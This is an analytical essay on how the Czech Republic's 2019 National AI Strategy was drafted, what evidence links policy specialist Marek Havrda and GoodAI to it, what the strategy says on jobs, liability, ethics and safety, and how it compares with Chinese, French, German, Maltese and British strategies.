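# Marek Havrda and the Czech National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2019

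## How the strategy was written, and what is known of Havrda's part (2016 to May 2019)

The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of the Czech Republic is a government plan for AI research, business, education and legislation, with goals that run to 2035. The Ministry of Industry and Trade led the drafting, and the cabinet of Prime Minister Andrej Babiš approved the strategy on 6 May 2019. This made the Czech Republic one of the first members of the European Union to have one.

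Marek Havrda is a Czech specialist in public policy. While the ministry was writing the strategy, he was in charge of AI policy and social impacts at GoodAI, a private company in Prague that works on general AI, meaning a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. He became a deputy minister in 2022. His name is not in the strategy's acknowledgements or in the author list of the study it was based on, so any case that he was involved has to rest on indirect evidence.

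### Havrda's career to 2019

Havrda specialises in impact assessment, a structured estimate, made before a decision, of how a law, policy or technology will affect people and the economy. At the European Commission he supported such assessments in health and consumer protection, according to the Prague Summit's *Marek Havrda*, an official biography from his time as deputy minister. An older conference profile, also titled *Marek Havrda*, also lists the information society and the use of behavioural economics in shaping policy. He returned to the Czech Republic in 2012 and worked on projects that drew on behavioural science, including a start-up called neopas.com. The OECD's *Marek Havrda*, a profile from his GoodAI years, describes him as on long-term personal leave from the Commission.

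He also led the impact assessment for a major piece of legislation at the Czech Ministry of Finance, advised the Ministry of Education on EU structural funds, and in 2014 joined the Impact Assessment Board of the Legislative Council, the government's advisory body on draft laws.

Havrda joined GoodAI in 2016. Marek Rosa had founded the company to develop and study general AI, according to *What's new at prg.ai*, a notice for an interview with Rosa. It also worked on commercial applications, according to ITAPA's speaker profile *Marek Havrda*, which lists Havrda as a strategy adviser responsible for planning around the long-term impacts of AI. His title was later director. In its farewell post, *New Horizons* (2022), GoodAI credits him with taking "an impact-assessment approach" to AI governance and with bringing social scientists into its policy work. Most of the policy work these profiles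 record took place in international bodies: the engineers' association IEEE and its Ethically Aligned Design initiative, the OECD's network of AI experts and, towards the end, UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, for which he led the development of an ethical impact assessment method.

### From the Coordinated Plan to the cabinet

On 7 December 2018 the European Commission published its Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, which encouraged member states to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019 (Zaza 2020, *AI policy in the Czech Republic*). The Czech government's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice* treats this as a deadline at the end of June. It also explains that the government kept close to the plan's structure so that the country would be well placed for funding from two EU programmes, Digital Europe and Horizon Europe, between 2021 and 2027.

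Work in Prague was already under way by then. In October 2018 the government had approved Digital Czechia, a programme whose goals included support for AI, and the Office of the Government had commissioned a study of the country's AI potential. The study's summary report, *Výzkum potenciálu rozvoje umělé inteligence v České republice* (2018), by Faťun, Kučera and colleagues, is dated 10 December, three days after the Coordinated Plan. Its fourteen authors came from the Technology Centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences, the Czech Technical University and the Academy's Institute of State and Law. The study had three parts, on the research and business base, on social and economic impacts, and on law and ethics.

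The part-study on impacts used an economic model of the skills each occupation requires to estimate that technology would be able to replace more than half of those skills in 11 per cent of occupations within five years, and in the great majority within thirty. Jobs with mid-level qualifications and pay were at higher risk, because automating low-paid manual work is often unprofitable and the technology for highly skilled creative work was still scarce. Faťun and colleagues listed the lack of a national AI strategy among the country's weaknesses and called for one as the first step. They then presented their findings at a workshop, where experts from the public sector, private companies and universities added to them.

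In mid-January 2019 the government's commissioner for information technology, the Office of the Government and the Ministry of Industry and Trade signed an agreement with the AI Platform of the Confederation of Industry, the main Czech employers' body. The Platform had members from business, universities and the state administration. Under the Czech government's *Memorandum o spolupráci* (2019), it was to take an active part in preparing, drafting and carrying out the national strategy, chiefly by taking part in the 2018 study and the work that followed from it. Technický týdeník reported in *Memorandum o spolupráci na rozvoji umělé inteligence* (2019) that Milena Jabůrková, who represented the Platform at the signing, said it would concentrate on regulation, ethics, education and access to data.

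The formal order followed on 28 January, when the cabinet, in resolution No. 82, gave the Ministry of Industry and Trade until 30 April to write the strategy. (The strategy's list of source documents also has the cabinet taking note of the study on 28 February. That looks like a slip, because the same list puts resolution No. 104 on 4 February.)

To ground the strategy in business practice, the Confederation of Industry surveyed companies that developed or used AI. It approached thousands of organisations, including other associations, as well as the general public, and 50 companies took part. Almost half of them had five or fewer full-time equivalent AI researchers. Because the sample was small and self-selected, the results illustrate what some Czech companies were doing but cannot be generalised to all of them.

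The ministry had a full draft by 18 March, seven weeks after the order. The Czech Ministry of Industry and Trade's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice* (2019) already had the seven chapters of the final version, each with a lead ministry or office. The draft went out for comment, and the comments of one business group survive. AMSP ČR (2019), the association of small and medium-sized enterprises, complained on 2 April that the transport sector had been little involved in preparing the strategy. The Ministry of Transport had no seat on the planned AI Committee, which was to coordinate the strategy's implementation, although it had been dealing with self-driving vehicles for about two years.

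The final version has a deputy transport minister on the committee, but not the two transport industry associations whose absence AMSP ČR had also noted. Other changes between March and May were larger. The committee grew from thirteen members to twenty, and the minister of industry and trade, who was also deputy prime minister, replaced a deputy minister as chair. Responsibility for law and ethics moved from the Ministry of Justice to the Office of the Government. The Ministry of Industry and Trade had planned in the draft to build a European centre of excellence in AI on an association called Prague.ai, but the final text bases it on a consortium of academic research institutes in Prague, under the ministry's direct coordination.

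That centre was very important to Prime Minister Babiš. The cabinet approved the strategy on 6 May. The government's press release, *Czech Republic is heading the elite while introducing the AI strategy* (2019), called the centre a prerequisite for a European "super hub", which Babiš claimed he had been working on for some months.

### Who wrote which chapters

*Being AIware* (2020), a country paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that draws on interviews, gives the fullest account of how the work was divided. The Office of the Government coordinated the process and the ministry did most of the writing. A director at the ministry assembled a team of ministry staff and one "independent external expert", whom the paper does not name, and assigned chapters to each member. The external expert received the chapters on business and on the social and economic impacts of AI, and worked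 on them with academic researchers. Academics in law and ethics wrote most of the chapter on those subjects. Representatives of the social partners, such as the chamber of commerce, also helped write some chapters.

During this phase the ministry and the researchers held a public workshop, mainly for technology companies, AI researchers and legal experts. One civil society organisation attended. The director then assembled the first draft, which all the ministries, the Chamber of Commerce and the academics reviewed at the same time. By the Center's count, the process took three months from mapping to publication. This fits the interval between the order of 28 January and the approval of 6 May if one excludes the 2018 study, which had already supplied much of the analysis.

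The Center credits the government with involving so many ministries and researchers in so short a time, but criticises it for giving human rights organisations no role and for putting speed ahead of consulting them. It recommended that the next version include a section on compliance with human rights, with criteria for human rights impact assessments, and that the government seek out groups that represent vulnerable people. The people it interviewed said that few Czech organisations working on civic freedoms thought in early 2019 that they could contribute, because they lacked technical knowledge and felt no urgency. Facial recognition and racial or gender bias in algorithms were not yet much on the agenda of such groups anywhere in Europe.

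This is a believable explanation of why the organisations did not come forward, but a weaker one of why the ministry did not invite them, since the drafters already knew of the subject. In the study of December 2018, Faťun and colleagues had listed algorithmic prejudice, the classification of people and intrusions into privacy among the main ethical problems of AI. The timetable was probably a bigger reason. With seven weeks from order to draft, the ministry turned to the people it already had at hand, namely Faťun and his colleagues and the employers with whom it had just signed an agreement.

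### The evidence on Havrda

Havrda is not one of the 2018 study's fourteen authors. In the strategy's acknowledgements, the Czech government thanks three expert platforms (Prague.ai, AICZECHIA and the Confederation of Industry's AI Platform), representatives of ministries, experts from the Academy of Sciences and "other individuals" who took an active part. The March draft has the same wording. Neither version names these individuals, so Havrda could be one of them, but the acknowledgements don't establish that he is.

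Jan Klesla, a former economics journalist, is a better candidate than Havrda for the Center's unnamed external expert. The expert came from outside the ministry and wrote about social and economic impacts. Social impacts were part of Havrda's job title, but the resemblance ends there. *Jan Klesla*, a short biography from the Institute of State and Law of the Czech Academy of Sciences, lists Klesla as a co-author of the strategy. In March 2019, while the draft was in preparation, he published *Czech Republic – Country of Robots*, a policy paper on the effects of automation on jobs, education and the welfare system, which is close to the expert's share of the strategy. Klesla (2019) argued that the country could become a model for all of Europe in its response to automation. Babiš's foreword to the strategy is headed "Vision – Czechia, country of robots" and has a passage on the Czech Republic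 as a model country for Europe.

Klesla also served at the ministry as national coordinator for European AI centres, so he may have been one of its own staff on the drafting team rather than the external expert. However, the strategy lists the appointment of such a coordinator as a task still to be done, which would fit an outside expert who took the post afterwards. It is plausible but unconfirmed that Klesla was the external expert. The idea that it was Havrda is unsupported.

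The strategy's appendix documents GoodAI's contact with the process. It lists some thirty private-sector entries for applied AI research, one of which GoodAI Research and GoodAI Applied share. The fields recorded for the two companies include finance, manufacturing and support for business processes, but not general AI or policy work. Since the Confederation had opened its survey to everyone, the entry does not show that GoodAI belonged to the AI Platform, let alone that anyone from the company commented on a draft.

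A smaller contribution by Havrda is plausible. The 2018 study included an expert workshop with participants from private companies, the ministry held a public workshop a few months later, and the AI Platform collected the views of business throughout. Havrda, who was head of AI policy at a Prague AI company and had experience at the Commission and in two Czech ministries, would have been a natural guest at any of these, but no attendance list or minutes show that he took part.

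Havrda could also have influenced the text through his documented seat on the Impact Assessment Board, but no evidence supports this. The board belongs to the Legislative Council, which the strategy lists among the bodies that were to cooperate on the chapter on law and ethics. However, they were to cooperate on carrying out the chapter after approval. In describing how the strategy came about, the government mentions public, private and research bodies, the wider expert community and the social partners, but no review by the board.

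The wording of the strategy is no better evidence of Havrda's part. One of its goals for 2027, a single system for evaluating the impacts of laws and ethical rules on AI, sounds like the work of someone with his background, but it has a nearer source. In December 2018, Faťun and colleagues had recommended continuous evaluation of these same impacts, and a specialised centre to assess AI's effects on society.

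Neither GoodAI's farewell post for Havrda nor his Prague Summit biography mentions the 2019 strategy. The post lists the OECD network, the World Government Summit, a European Commission report on humans and societies in the age of AI, and the UNESCO agreement. The biography covers much of the same ground and adds the IEEE standard that he co-authored, his work for the two Czech ministries and the Impact Assessment Board. Such omissions usually prove little, but this one is some evidence that he did not play a leading part. The biography introduces a deputy minister of the Czech government and covers his earlier domestic posts, so a leading part in the country's first AI strategy would have been odd to leave out. The two texts don't show whether he contributed in a smaller way, such as by attending a workshop or commenting on a draft, because biographies would not normally mention that.

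## What the strategy says on ethics, law and social impacts (May 2019)

The strategy's seven chapters follow the areas of the Coordinated Plan. Each chapter first names a lead ministry or office and a second body that shares the work. It then summarises the current situation, drawing mostly on the 2018 study and the Confederation of Industry's survey, and sets goals for 2021, 2027 and 2035, dates that largely match the EU's budget periods. Each chapter also lists tools, such as grant programmes, analyses or changes in the law, which serve all its goals and have no deadlines.

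The strategy gave the lead bodies no new powers. The Czech government's introduction to the strategy left the legal division of tasks between ministries unchanged and kept their existing sector strategies in force. A lead body could convene working groups and report to the AI Committee, but it could not order another ministry to act. The cabinet was to receive a progress report every year and a proposal to revise the goals and tools after 2021.

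| Chapter | Lead body | Shares the work | Main plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research and development | Ministry of Industry and Trade | Council for Research, Development and Innovation | European centre of excellence, testing centre, hubs that pass research on to firms |
| 2. Funding and investment | Ministry of Industry and Trade | CzechInvest, the state investment agency | Grants for AI research, support for start-ups, venture capital |
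| 3. Industry, services and public administration | Ministry of Industry and Trade | AI Platform of the Confederation of Industry | Access to public data, pilot projects in health care and administration |
| 4. Education | Ministry of Education | Council of Economic and Social Agreement (government, employers and unions) | New degree programmes, school reform, retraining |
| 5. Labour market and social system | Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs | Council of Economic and Social Agreement | Monitoring of jobs, changes to benefits, rules for new forms of work |
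| 6. Law, ethics, consumer protection and security | Office of the Government | Institute of State and Law | Liability, access to data, Expert Platform |
| 7. International cooperation | Office of the Government | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI on the agenda of the Czech EU presidency in 2022 |

The chapters on research and education also cover social impacts. The government wanted to attach a research centre to the centre of excellence by 2021, where scholars in the humanities and social sciences would study how AI affects the economy, society and the law. It also planned a doctoral programme on the social, economic, security and legal effects of AI, with the first graduates by 2027.

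### Jobs and the social system

Chapter 4 gives the forecast behind the social measures. Within five years, technology would be able to replace some of the skills of 1.3 million Czech employees, mainly routine ones. The number of employees affected would rise to 2.2 million within 15 years and nearly 3.4 million within 30.

These figures come from the 2018 study. Faťun and colleagues divided human work into sixteen abilities, such as fine motor control, creativity and the recognition of familiar patterns. They used O*NET, an American database of occupations, to find the level of each ability that a job requires. Their estimates of when machines would reach that level came from the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm. They expected machines to match planning and pattern recognition among the first abilities, and natural language understanding near the end, together with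 social and emotional skills. Large language models upset that order within a few years, so the longer-term figures are a poor guide to which jobs are exposed.

The forecast counts people who have some replaceable skills, not people who will lose their jobs. Faťun and colleagues warned that it measures only technical potential. Before an employer replaces a worker, the machine has to be cheaper, the law has to allow it and the public has to accept it. They therefore expected replacement to go more slowly than the model suggested, and their summary report discusses only the five-year results in detail. Chapter 4 repeats the three totals without this warning, which makes them look more like a timetable than Faťun and colleagues intended.

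According to chapter 5, however, an overall loss of jobs was unlikely. Machines would take over routine and strenuous work and free people for more creative, higher-value work, so new jobs should make up for those lost. Demographic trends would also leave developed countries short of workers, and automation could fill some of the gaps. Faťun and colleagues had expected the new jobs mainly in non-routine work that requires knowledge, social and emotional skills or technical ability. They also cited a model by the consultancy Deloitte in which full use of automation could bring average economic growth of 3.9 per cent a year over 16 years, provided the workforce adapted.

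This reassurance is less well supported than the forecast. The model in the 2018 study estimated how many skills machines could replace, but not how many jobs would arise, and Deloitte's result assumes that workers adapt. The drafters recognised that much depended on workers adapting. Most people who lost a job would need retraining to find one that was as good or better, and some would take much longer than others. The drafters expected deeper problems in socially excluded regions, and more inequality and discrimination, if the country handled the change badly. They also foresaw a temporary rise in unemployment, both structural (people lack the skills that vacancies require) and frictional (people are between jobs). The middle class would be among the groups hit hardest, so the effects could be political as well as economic. The 2018 study had identified Ústí and Karlovy Vary as the regions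 likely to suffer most.

Because the drafters thought nobody could estimate the changes in advance, they planned to prepare instruments first and use them once automation disrupted the labour market. By 2021 the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs was to:

- track trends in each sector and update the national catalogue of occupations, with employers and employees taking part;
- look for other sources of revenue in case income from taxes and social insurance fell;
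- define the legal position of people who work through online platforms, so that they paid tax, had social insurance and did not slide into precarious work;
- study shorter working hours at certain stages of life, and the effects of remote work;
- propose changes to social security and pensions;
- help people to become self-employed, through advice, training, grants, cheap loans or tax write-offs.

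The strategy called for the benefit system to be adapted by 2027 to support people moving into new occupations. Its goals for 2035 are broader and include preventing long-term unemployment among disadvantaged groups. The tools include support for older and low-skilled workers, measures against the division of jobs into men's and women's, especially in IT and teaching, and the use of AI in social care to help people stay in their own homes. The strategy also mentions "new social models" for people changing jobs, without naming any. The corresponding passage in the 2018 study describes Finland's basic income experiment as a failure and recommends testing different forms of support in practice.

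The chapter is thorough in listing the problems automation could cause but weaker as a plan. Seven of its eleven goals for 2021 are analyses, definitions or proposals, and none of its goals for any year includes a numerical target. The hopeful view of employment depends on retraining, which falls mainly under chapter 4 and the Ministry of Education, also without a target for how many people to retrain. Several items in the list of tools appear twice in almost the same words, possibly because the drafters had little time.

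### Law and ethics

Chapter 6 notes that Czech law in this field depends heavily on the European Union. It aims for legislation that is friendly to research and new business models and gives investors certainty, while keeping a high level of protection for fundamental rights. Most of the goals for 2021 are therefore analyses and public consultations to prepare the country for European rules or find obstacles in Czech ones.

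Liability for harm is the most difficult subject on the list. By 2021 the Office of the Government was to have an analysis of how Czech law and European principles of liability apply to autonomous systems, especially those that keep learning while in use. The 2018 study sets out the problem. Under the Czech Civil Code, a person who claims damages normally has to prove what caused the harm, and the courts demand practical certainty, not just a probability. Such proof may be impossible if the system is opaque and its developer, data suppliers and infrastructure operator could all have contributed to the harm. If the system also keeps changing by itself, looking for a cause or for anyone's fault may make no sense.

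Faťun and colleagues considered two remedies. The law could presume the causal link and leave it to the party with the most information to disprove it, or compulsory insurance could pay the victim when nobody can establish the cause. They added that insurance should not remove all responsibility, so that developers and users still have a reason to take care. The strategy mentions compulsory insurance as a possibility but does not choose between the remedies. That was reasonable in May 2019, since a European Commission expert group on liability was due to report in June and the study had found the existing rules usable for the time being.

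A related goal for 2027 is a legal framework for acts carried out through autonomous systems, along with privacy protection when someone makes a "digital copy" of a person. When a program with some autonomy concludes a contract for its user, either side could later argue that the contract is void because no person intended it. The study recommended a special provision in the Civil Code, which the strategy turned into the plan for a legal framework.

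Two other measures would give developers room to experiment. A regulatory sandbox is a protected environment in which firms develop and test a technology under a regulator's supervision. According to the study, sandboxes had already proved useful in finance, and the government planned to find out which other sectors would suit them. The study uses the term "data trust" for a store of data free of legal restrictions, on which developers can train AI systems. It left open what legal form a data trust should take in Czech law. The 2021 goal for data trusts went further than the one for sandboxes, because it included drafting and adopting the necessary changes in the law after an analysis and a public consultation.

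The strategy left codes of ethics for individual industries until 2027 and described them as good practice that would help the country compete. The codes would be voluntary, but they could acquire legal force. Czech courts can correct a plainly unjust result by appealing to "good morals". Faťun and colleagues expected codes of ethics to influence how judges understood this term and how much care they demanded of developers.

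In certification, an independent body confirms that a product meets a standard. The strategy called for a proposal in 2021 to certify the cybersecurity of AI products and services, in line with the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Laboratories to do this work were to follow by 2027. The study favoured certification because the law often states security duties in general terms, and a certificate gives a firm more assurance that it has met them. Separately, the state and private companies would together develop a certified method for auditing AI systems.

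The Expert Platform, a forum of specialists on the law and ethics of AI, illustrates how the strategy assigned its goals to responsible bodies. It grew out of the specialised centre that the 2018 study had recommended. According to Krausová's *Czech Republic's AI Observatory and Forum*, the recommendation became a short-term goal in the strategy, which for 2021 called for a platform to monitor legal and ethical rules at home and abroad with regard to the needs of AI research, development and use. Under the corresponding tool, the platform was to be modelled on the observatories and forums set up by the European Commission and to draw its members from universities, business and non-governmental organisations. The Office of the Government was the lead body and answerable for the result. The Institute of State and Law, where Krausová works, was to help organise the platform, and the bodies expected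 to cooperate included the Ministry of Justice, the cybersecurity agency and the telecommunications regulator. The platform started work in February 2020.

The platform was to monitor the rules that apply to AI, a narrower remit than that of the centre proposed in the study, which would have examined AI's effects on society. According to Krausová, its main objectives were to find legal obstacles to AI and propose how to remove them, issue legal and ethical recommendations, provide space for public debate and take part in international discussions. The separate system planned for 2027 was to evaluate laws and ethical rules. Its stated purposes are support for research and use of AI, Czech competitiveness and cybersecurity, with no mention of the people whom AI systems affect.

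### The EU guidelines and the place of rights

On 8 April 2019, four weeks before the cabinet approved the strategy, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The experts based it on four principles, namely respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, and derived seven requirements from them:

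- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

Anas Zaza, an external analyst at the Czech Institute for Politics and Society, compared the strategy with these guidelines in a policy paper for the European Liberal Forum in December 2020. Zaza read the text closely and assessed it mainly against the seven requirements, using material from the OECD and the Commission's AI Watch as background. Zaza found the strategy well structured and in line with the general European approach, but found no explicit link to the requirements. The strategy does not name the four principles either, and its list of source documents omits the expert group's publications. Zaza also found little concrete on holding AI systems accountable to citizens,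 and thought a later version could say more about privacy and control over data.

The recommendations are more specific. Zaza wanted supporting documents to explain how much human control different kinds of systems need. AI systems should withstand attacks and have a fallback plan. Organisations should record a system's decisions and the process that led to them, so that others can trace errors.

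Timing explains part of the gap, because the ministry had finished its full draft three weeks before the guidelines came out. The final text does refer to them three times in chapter 6, as part of the EU's strategic aims, as a subject for public consultation by 2021, and as a standard for the development and use of AI by 2027. The government had accepted the guidelines in general but had not yet worked out what each requirement would mean in practice.

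The strategy covers the requirements unevenly, though Zaza does not grade it on each one. It addresses privacy through an analysis of risks in the existing law and through model procedures for data protection impact assessments, which EU law requires before some risky uses of personal data. The work on liability and auditing relates to accountability, the certification of cybersecurity to robustness, and chapter 5 to societal well-being. The strategy lists explainable AI as a field for Czech research but does not require those who build or use AI systems to make them explainable. Chapter 6 has no measure on human oversight.

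The lack of measures on discrimination is harder to excuse. In his foreword, Babiš promised to prevent discrimination and to set rules for algorithms that make decisions about people in everyday life. The strategy's opening summary lists a review of legislation, with emphasis on preventing discrimination, among the key measures of chapter 6. But the chapter itself contains no measures on discrimination or on such algorithms. Consumer protection is in the chapter's title but appears only once in its goals, at the end of a list that starts with faster access to data.

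Zaza's overall judgement is in the paper's subtitle, "Strong business focus, welcoming towards foreign investment". Zaza offers rather thin evidence for it, mainly a list of what seem to be the strategy's keywords, including competitiveness, research, skills and commercially viable innovation. The goals of chapter 6 support the judgement better. Of the fifteen for 2021, five aim to remove legal obstacles, open up data or make testing easier, while two are mainly about protecting privacy. This emphasis goes back to the 2018 study, which assessed the law primarily for legal certainty and room for innovation and looked for the least intrusive remedies. Chapter 5 fits the description less well, because much of it concerns the security of workers, and unions help carry it out.

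The drafters disagreed. They told the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that human rights were inherent in the whole strategy and that every new policy had to comply with existing rights and international law. They included no separate chapter on rights because the Coordinated Plan had none. Their position has some merit, because the EU's data protection regulation already gave people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, and it applied whether or not the strategy repeated it.

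But the same argument would have made much of chapter 6 unnecessary. Czech law already had rules on liability, and the strategy still called for an analysis because of doubts that they would work for self-learning systems. Discrimination by an algorithm raises a similar difficulty, since the person affected may be unable to find out how the system reached its decision. If the liability rules needed checking, so did the rules on discrimination, but no lead body had that task.

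The government was more explicit about rights in a position paper it prepared for the EU later in 2019. According to the AI Observatory and Forum's summary, the government advised against overregulating AI at the start and favoured self-regulation and non-binding rules based on good practice. It also called for "red lines" across all sectors to protect fundamental rights and give firms legal certainty.

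## Safety and long-term risk compared with other national strategies

Czech has a single word, *bezpečnost*, for safety (a system does no harm by accident) and security (nobody can attack or abuse it). The 2019 strategy uses the word in both senses, often without specifying which, and more of its concrete measures address security than safety. In his foreword, Babiš wrote that AI should be trustworthy but above all *bezpečná* and responsible. He supported this by citing the country's record in defence and protection against cyberattacks, and called the country a safe "cyber-harbour" in the heart of Europe.

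### What the government promised on safety

The foreword promises to ensure the safety of driverless cars, robots and autonomous weapons, "wherever people and intelligent machines meet". The chapters cover these unevenly. For cars, the Czech government planned to bring AI and its ethical aspects into an existing working group on autonomous driving at the Ministry of Transport. It also wanted a European testing centre by 2021, for either advanced manufacturing or advanced transport systems. Robots that work beside people come up in the planned analysis of liability. Autonomous weapons do not appear again after the foreword, although the Ministry of Defence had a seat on the AI Committee and defence was a priority field for research.

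The strategy planned some funding for safety research. By 2021 the country's two main research funders, the Technology Agency and the Grant Agency, were to open calls for AI projects. The strategy lists the effects of AI on cybersecurity and the safety of technologies that use AI as examples of what the calls could cover, but it gives no sums. At least one of the hubs that pass research on to firms was to concentrate on security and resilience. The country had a small base for this work. Universities and the Academy of Sciences reported the equivalent of 678 full-time AI researchers, about 26 of them in security and defence, and 23 per cent of the companies in the Confederation of Industry's survey developed AI for that field.

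The strategy's most ambitious safety measure, due by 2027, was an interdisciplinary platform to develop and apply methods for checking how AI affects safety and resilience, above all in critical systems. The platform was also to design metrics for comparing how well public and private bodies are prepared for emergencies, and to set standards for evaluating AI systems, products and services objectively. As described, it closely resembles the AI safety institutes that several governments founded from 2023 onwards. However, it was mainly to examine the resilience of systems that use AI, whereas the institutes also test whether a model itself has dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon. The strategy doesn't define "critical systems" or give the platform a budget.

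In the strategy, "long-term" refers to the goals for 2035. The goals on safety are general and call for standards for safety, personal data and fundamental rights in the research, development and use of AI, and for a legal system that can adapt quickly to new technology. Such a system would be useful if AI became far more capable, but the stated reasons for it are innovation and legal certainty.

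The full Czech text does not mention general AI, superintelligence, existential risk or the loss of human control over AI. The closest passage covers liability for harm caused by systems that keep learning while in use, but does not address whether the operator could still stop them. The strategy mentions a race only once, in chapter 3, and presents it as something to win. It warns that if Europe fails in the "global race for technological dominance", Europe and the Czech economy, which has close ties to German industry, could lose up to half of their value added, mainly in car making.

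### What Havrda and GoodAI were publishing

GoodAI was worried about a different kind of race, in which developers competing to build general AI first have a reason to cut corners on safety because caution takes time. *AI Policy and Society*, the policy section of the company's blog, describes its work on this problem. In 2017 GoodAI held a workshop in Tokyo with 14 participants on avoiding such a race, and worked with a partner organisation, the AI Roadmap Institute, to visualise how one could develop. It then offered $15,000 in prizes for suggestions on reducing the risks, as a round of its General AI Challenge, and later held another workshop in Berlin.

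This work continued while the Czech strategy was taking shape. A September 2018 post in GoodAI's *AI Policy and Society* covered roadmapping the AI race, a method for setting out possible futures and finding where problems or opportunities might arise. That year the company also organised the Human-Level AI Conference in Prague, which more than 500 people attended, and used it to try out a survey of public opinion on general AI. A February 2019 post suggested that teaching virtues to AI might be a good way to make it safe.

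In *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*, Havrda (2019) reported on a meeting of some 250 AI experts in Dubai, where he chaired a subcommittee on gradual economic and social changes due to AI. He thought that people already understood immediate risks, such as those to privacy and cybersecurity, and the "so-called existential risks" relatively well, but understood mid-term risks less well. Because technology moves faster than regulation, he argued, governments needed to study mid-term risks early enough to identify the points at which they might have to act.

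Havrda did not dismiss existential risks, though he thought that being able to describe a danger was a long way from knowing how to prevent it. He called for a much more collaborative effort to build general AI, a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, which would bring the best minds together under the highest possible security and give private developers incentives to take part. He also wanted agreements on how to distribute the benefits of general AI, possibly through a separate body with representatives of governments, the public, non-governmental organisations and business.

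His subcommittee dealt with matters closer to the Czech strategy. Its main idea was that rules outside the labour market could smooth the move to automation. Regulators could require a person to stay involved in some personal services for consumer safety. A "tax on attention" would charge companies according to how much of their users' time they took up, which should push them towards more valuable services. Companies could deduct an investment from their taxes at once rather than over many years if they also had a clear plan for their staff. Havrda added that new rules should not damage competitiveness and that governments should watch for loss of human autonomy.

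The two agendas overlap most on automation. In both, the transition is expected to be long and people who have to change jobs are a concern (Chapter 5 of the strategy), but the instruments differ. The Czech government planned to support investment in automation, especially in small and medium-sized firms, but did not tie the support to a plan for employees. It also intended to keep adjusting the tax system to automation, but the strategy does not mention taxing attention or requiring a human being to stay involved in certain services.

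The planned European centre of excellence partly resembled Havrda's CERN for AI, since both would have concentrated researchers. The centre was meant to strengthen Czech and European competitiveness and pass research on to firms, while Havrda's version was meant to make the development of general AI cooperative and secure. Babiš's promise that everyone would share in the benefits of breakthrough technologies also partly matched Havrda's idea of an agreement on the gains from general AI, but Babiš was writing about Czech workers and retraining.

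GoodAI and the Czech government took different positions on autonomous weapons. In August 2017 GoodAI had joined more than a hundred other companies in an open letter that urged the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The government's promise to make such weapons safe seems to assume that they will exist. The positions could be reconciled if Babiš meant only defensive or closely supervised systems, but the foreword does not say so.

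The strategy does not discuss races between developers, the governance of general AI or existential risk. Havrda's post appeared on 15 February 2019, while the ministry was writing its draft, so the drafters could have read it, but nothing shows that they did. The similarities on automation are not a sign of his influence either, because the drafters already had their analysis of jobs and skills from the December 2018 study.

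### Five other national strategies

The table compares the main provisions of five other national strategies to show whether the Czech omission was unusual. China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The French strategy of March 2018 drew on *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. Germany adopted its Artificial Intelligence Strategy in November 2018. Malta, a much smaller EU member than the Czech Republic, published *The Ultimate AI Launchpad* in October 2019, and the United Kingdom published its National AI Strategy in September 2021.

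| Strategy | General AI | Loss of control or catastrophic misuse | Research related to safety | Testing and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic, 2019 | Absent | Absent; misuse only in general terms | Grants for cybersecurity and the safety of AI-based technologies | Testing centre by 2021, platform for critical systems by 2027 |
| China, 2017 | A topic for basic research | AI must stay "controllable" | Methods for testing the security of algorithms | System for monitoring and evaluating AI safety |
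| France, 2018 (Villani report) | No main measure | No main measure | Explaining how algorithms reach results | Public experts able to audit algorithms |
| Germany, 2018 | Named as "strong AI" and set aside | No main measure | Transparent and traceable AI systems | Observatory for AI in work and society |
| Malta, 2019 | No main measure | No main measure | No separate programme | National certification of AI systems |
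| United Kingdom, 2021 | Named as a long-term risk | Both | Work with researchers on catastrophic risks | Pilot of a hub for AI standards |

The Czech Republic was typical of the EU members in the table. France and Germany were larger and did more AI research, but neither built policy around general AI. Their safety research mainly aimed to make the decisions of existing systems understandable, a field that the Czech strategy also lists among its research strengths.

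The German government distinguished "strong" AI, which would equal or surpass human intellectual abilities, from "weak" AI, which solves specific problems, and stated that its strategy was about weak AI. Nothing in the Czech text indicates that anyone considered which kind to address.

The Chinese plan mentions general AI without treating it as a danger. It lists mathematical models of general AI among the theories that researchers should develop. Its requirement that AI remain safe, reliable and controllable covers national security and social stability as well as technical reliability, so it is not clear evidence of concern that an AI system might escape human control. For the long term, the plan emphasizes social ethics.

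Only the British strategy addresses long-term risk directly. In it, the government said that it took seriously the risk of general AI that is not aligned with human values, and it committed to working with defence, national security and leading researchers to prevent catastrophic risks. The strategy came more than two years after the Czech cabinet's decision, and Britain was home to DeepMind, a leading developer of general AI. It still did not create a body to test advanced models. The government set one up in November 2023, the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

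Malta's certification scheme shows that a small state could build its own means of checking AI. But such certification tests whether a particular product meets set requirements, so the Maltese government would have learned little from it about the risks of more advanced AI developed abroad.

Most of these governments have since changed course or added to their plans. Germany updated its strategy in December 2020 and raised planned spending through 2025 from three billion to five billion euros. France began a second phase in 2021 and set up a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI in January 2025. The United Kingdom published its AI Opportunities Action Plan the same month. In China, a national standards committee issued a safety governance framework in 2024 that includes the loss of human control among future risks, and the State Council issued guidelines in 2025 on spreading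 AI through the economy. Malta's strategy runs to 2030.

### Was the silence reasonable?

There is a good case that the Czech strategy was right to concentrate on jobs, liability and access to data, which the ministries could do something about. The strategy followed the EU's Coordinated Plan, and Czech law on AI would depend largely on the EU. The country had strong academic groups but no company close in scale to the leading AI developers, so a Czech rule on races between developers would have applied to almost none of the important ones. Germany and France had more influence and made much the same choice.

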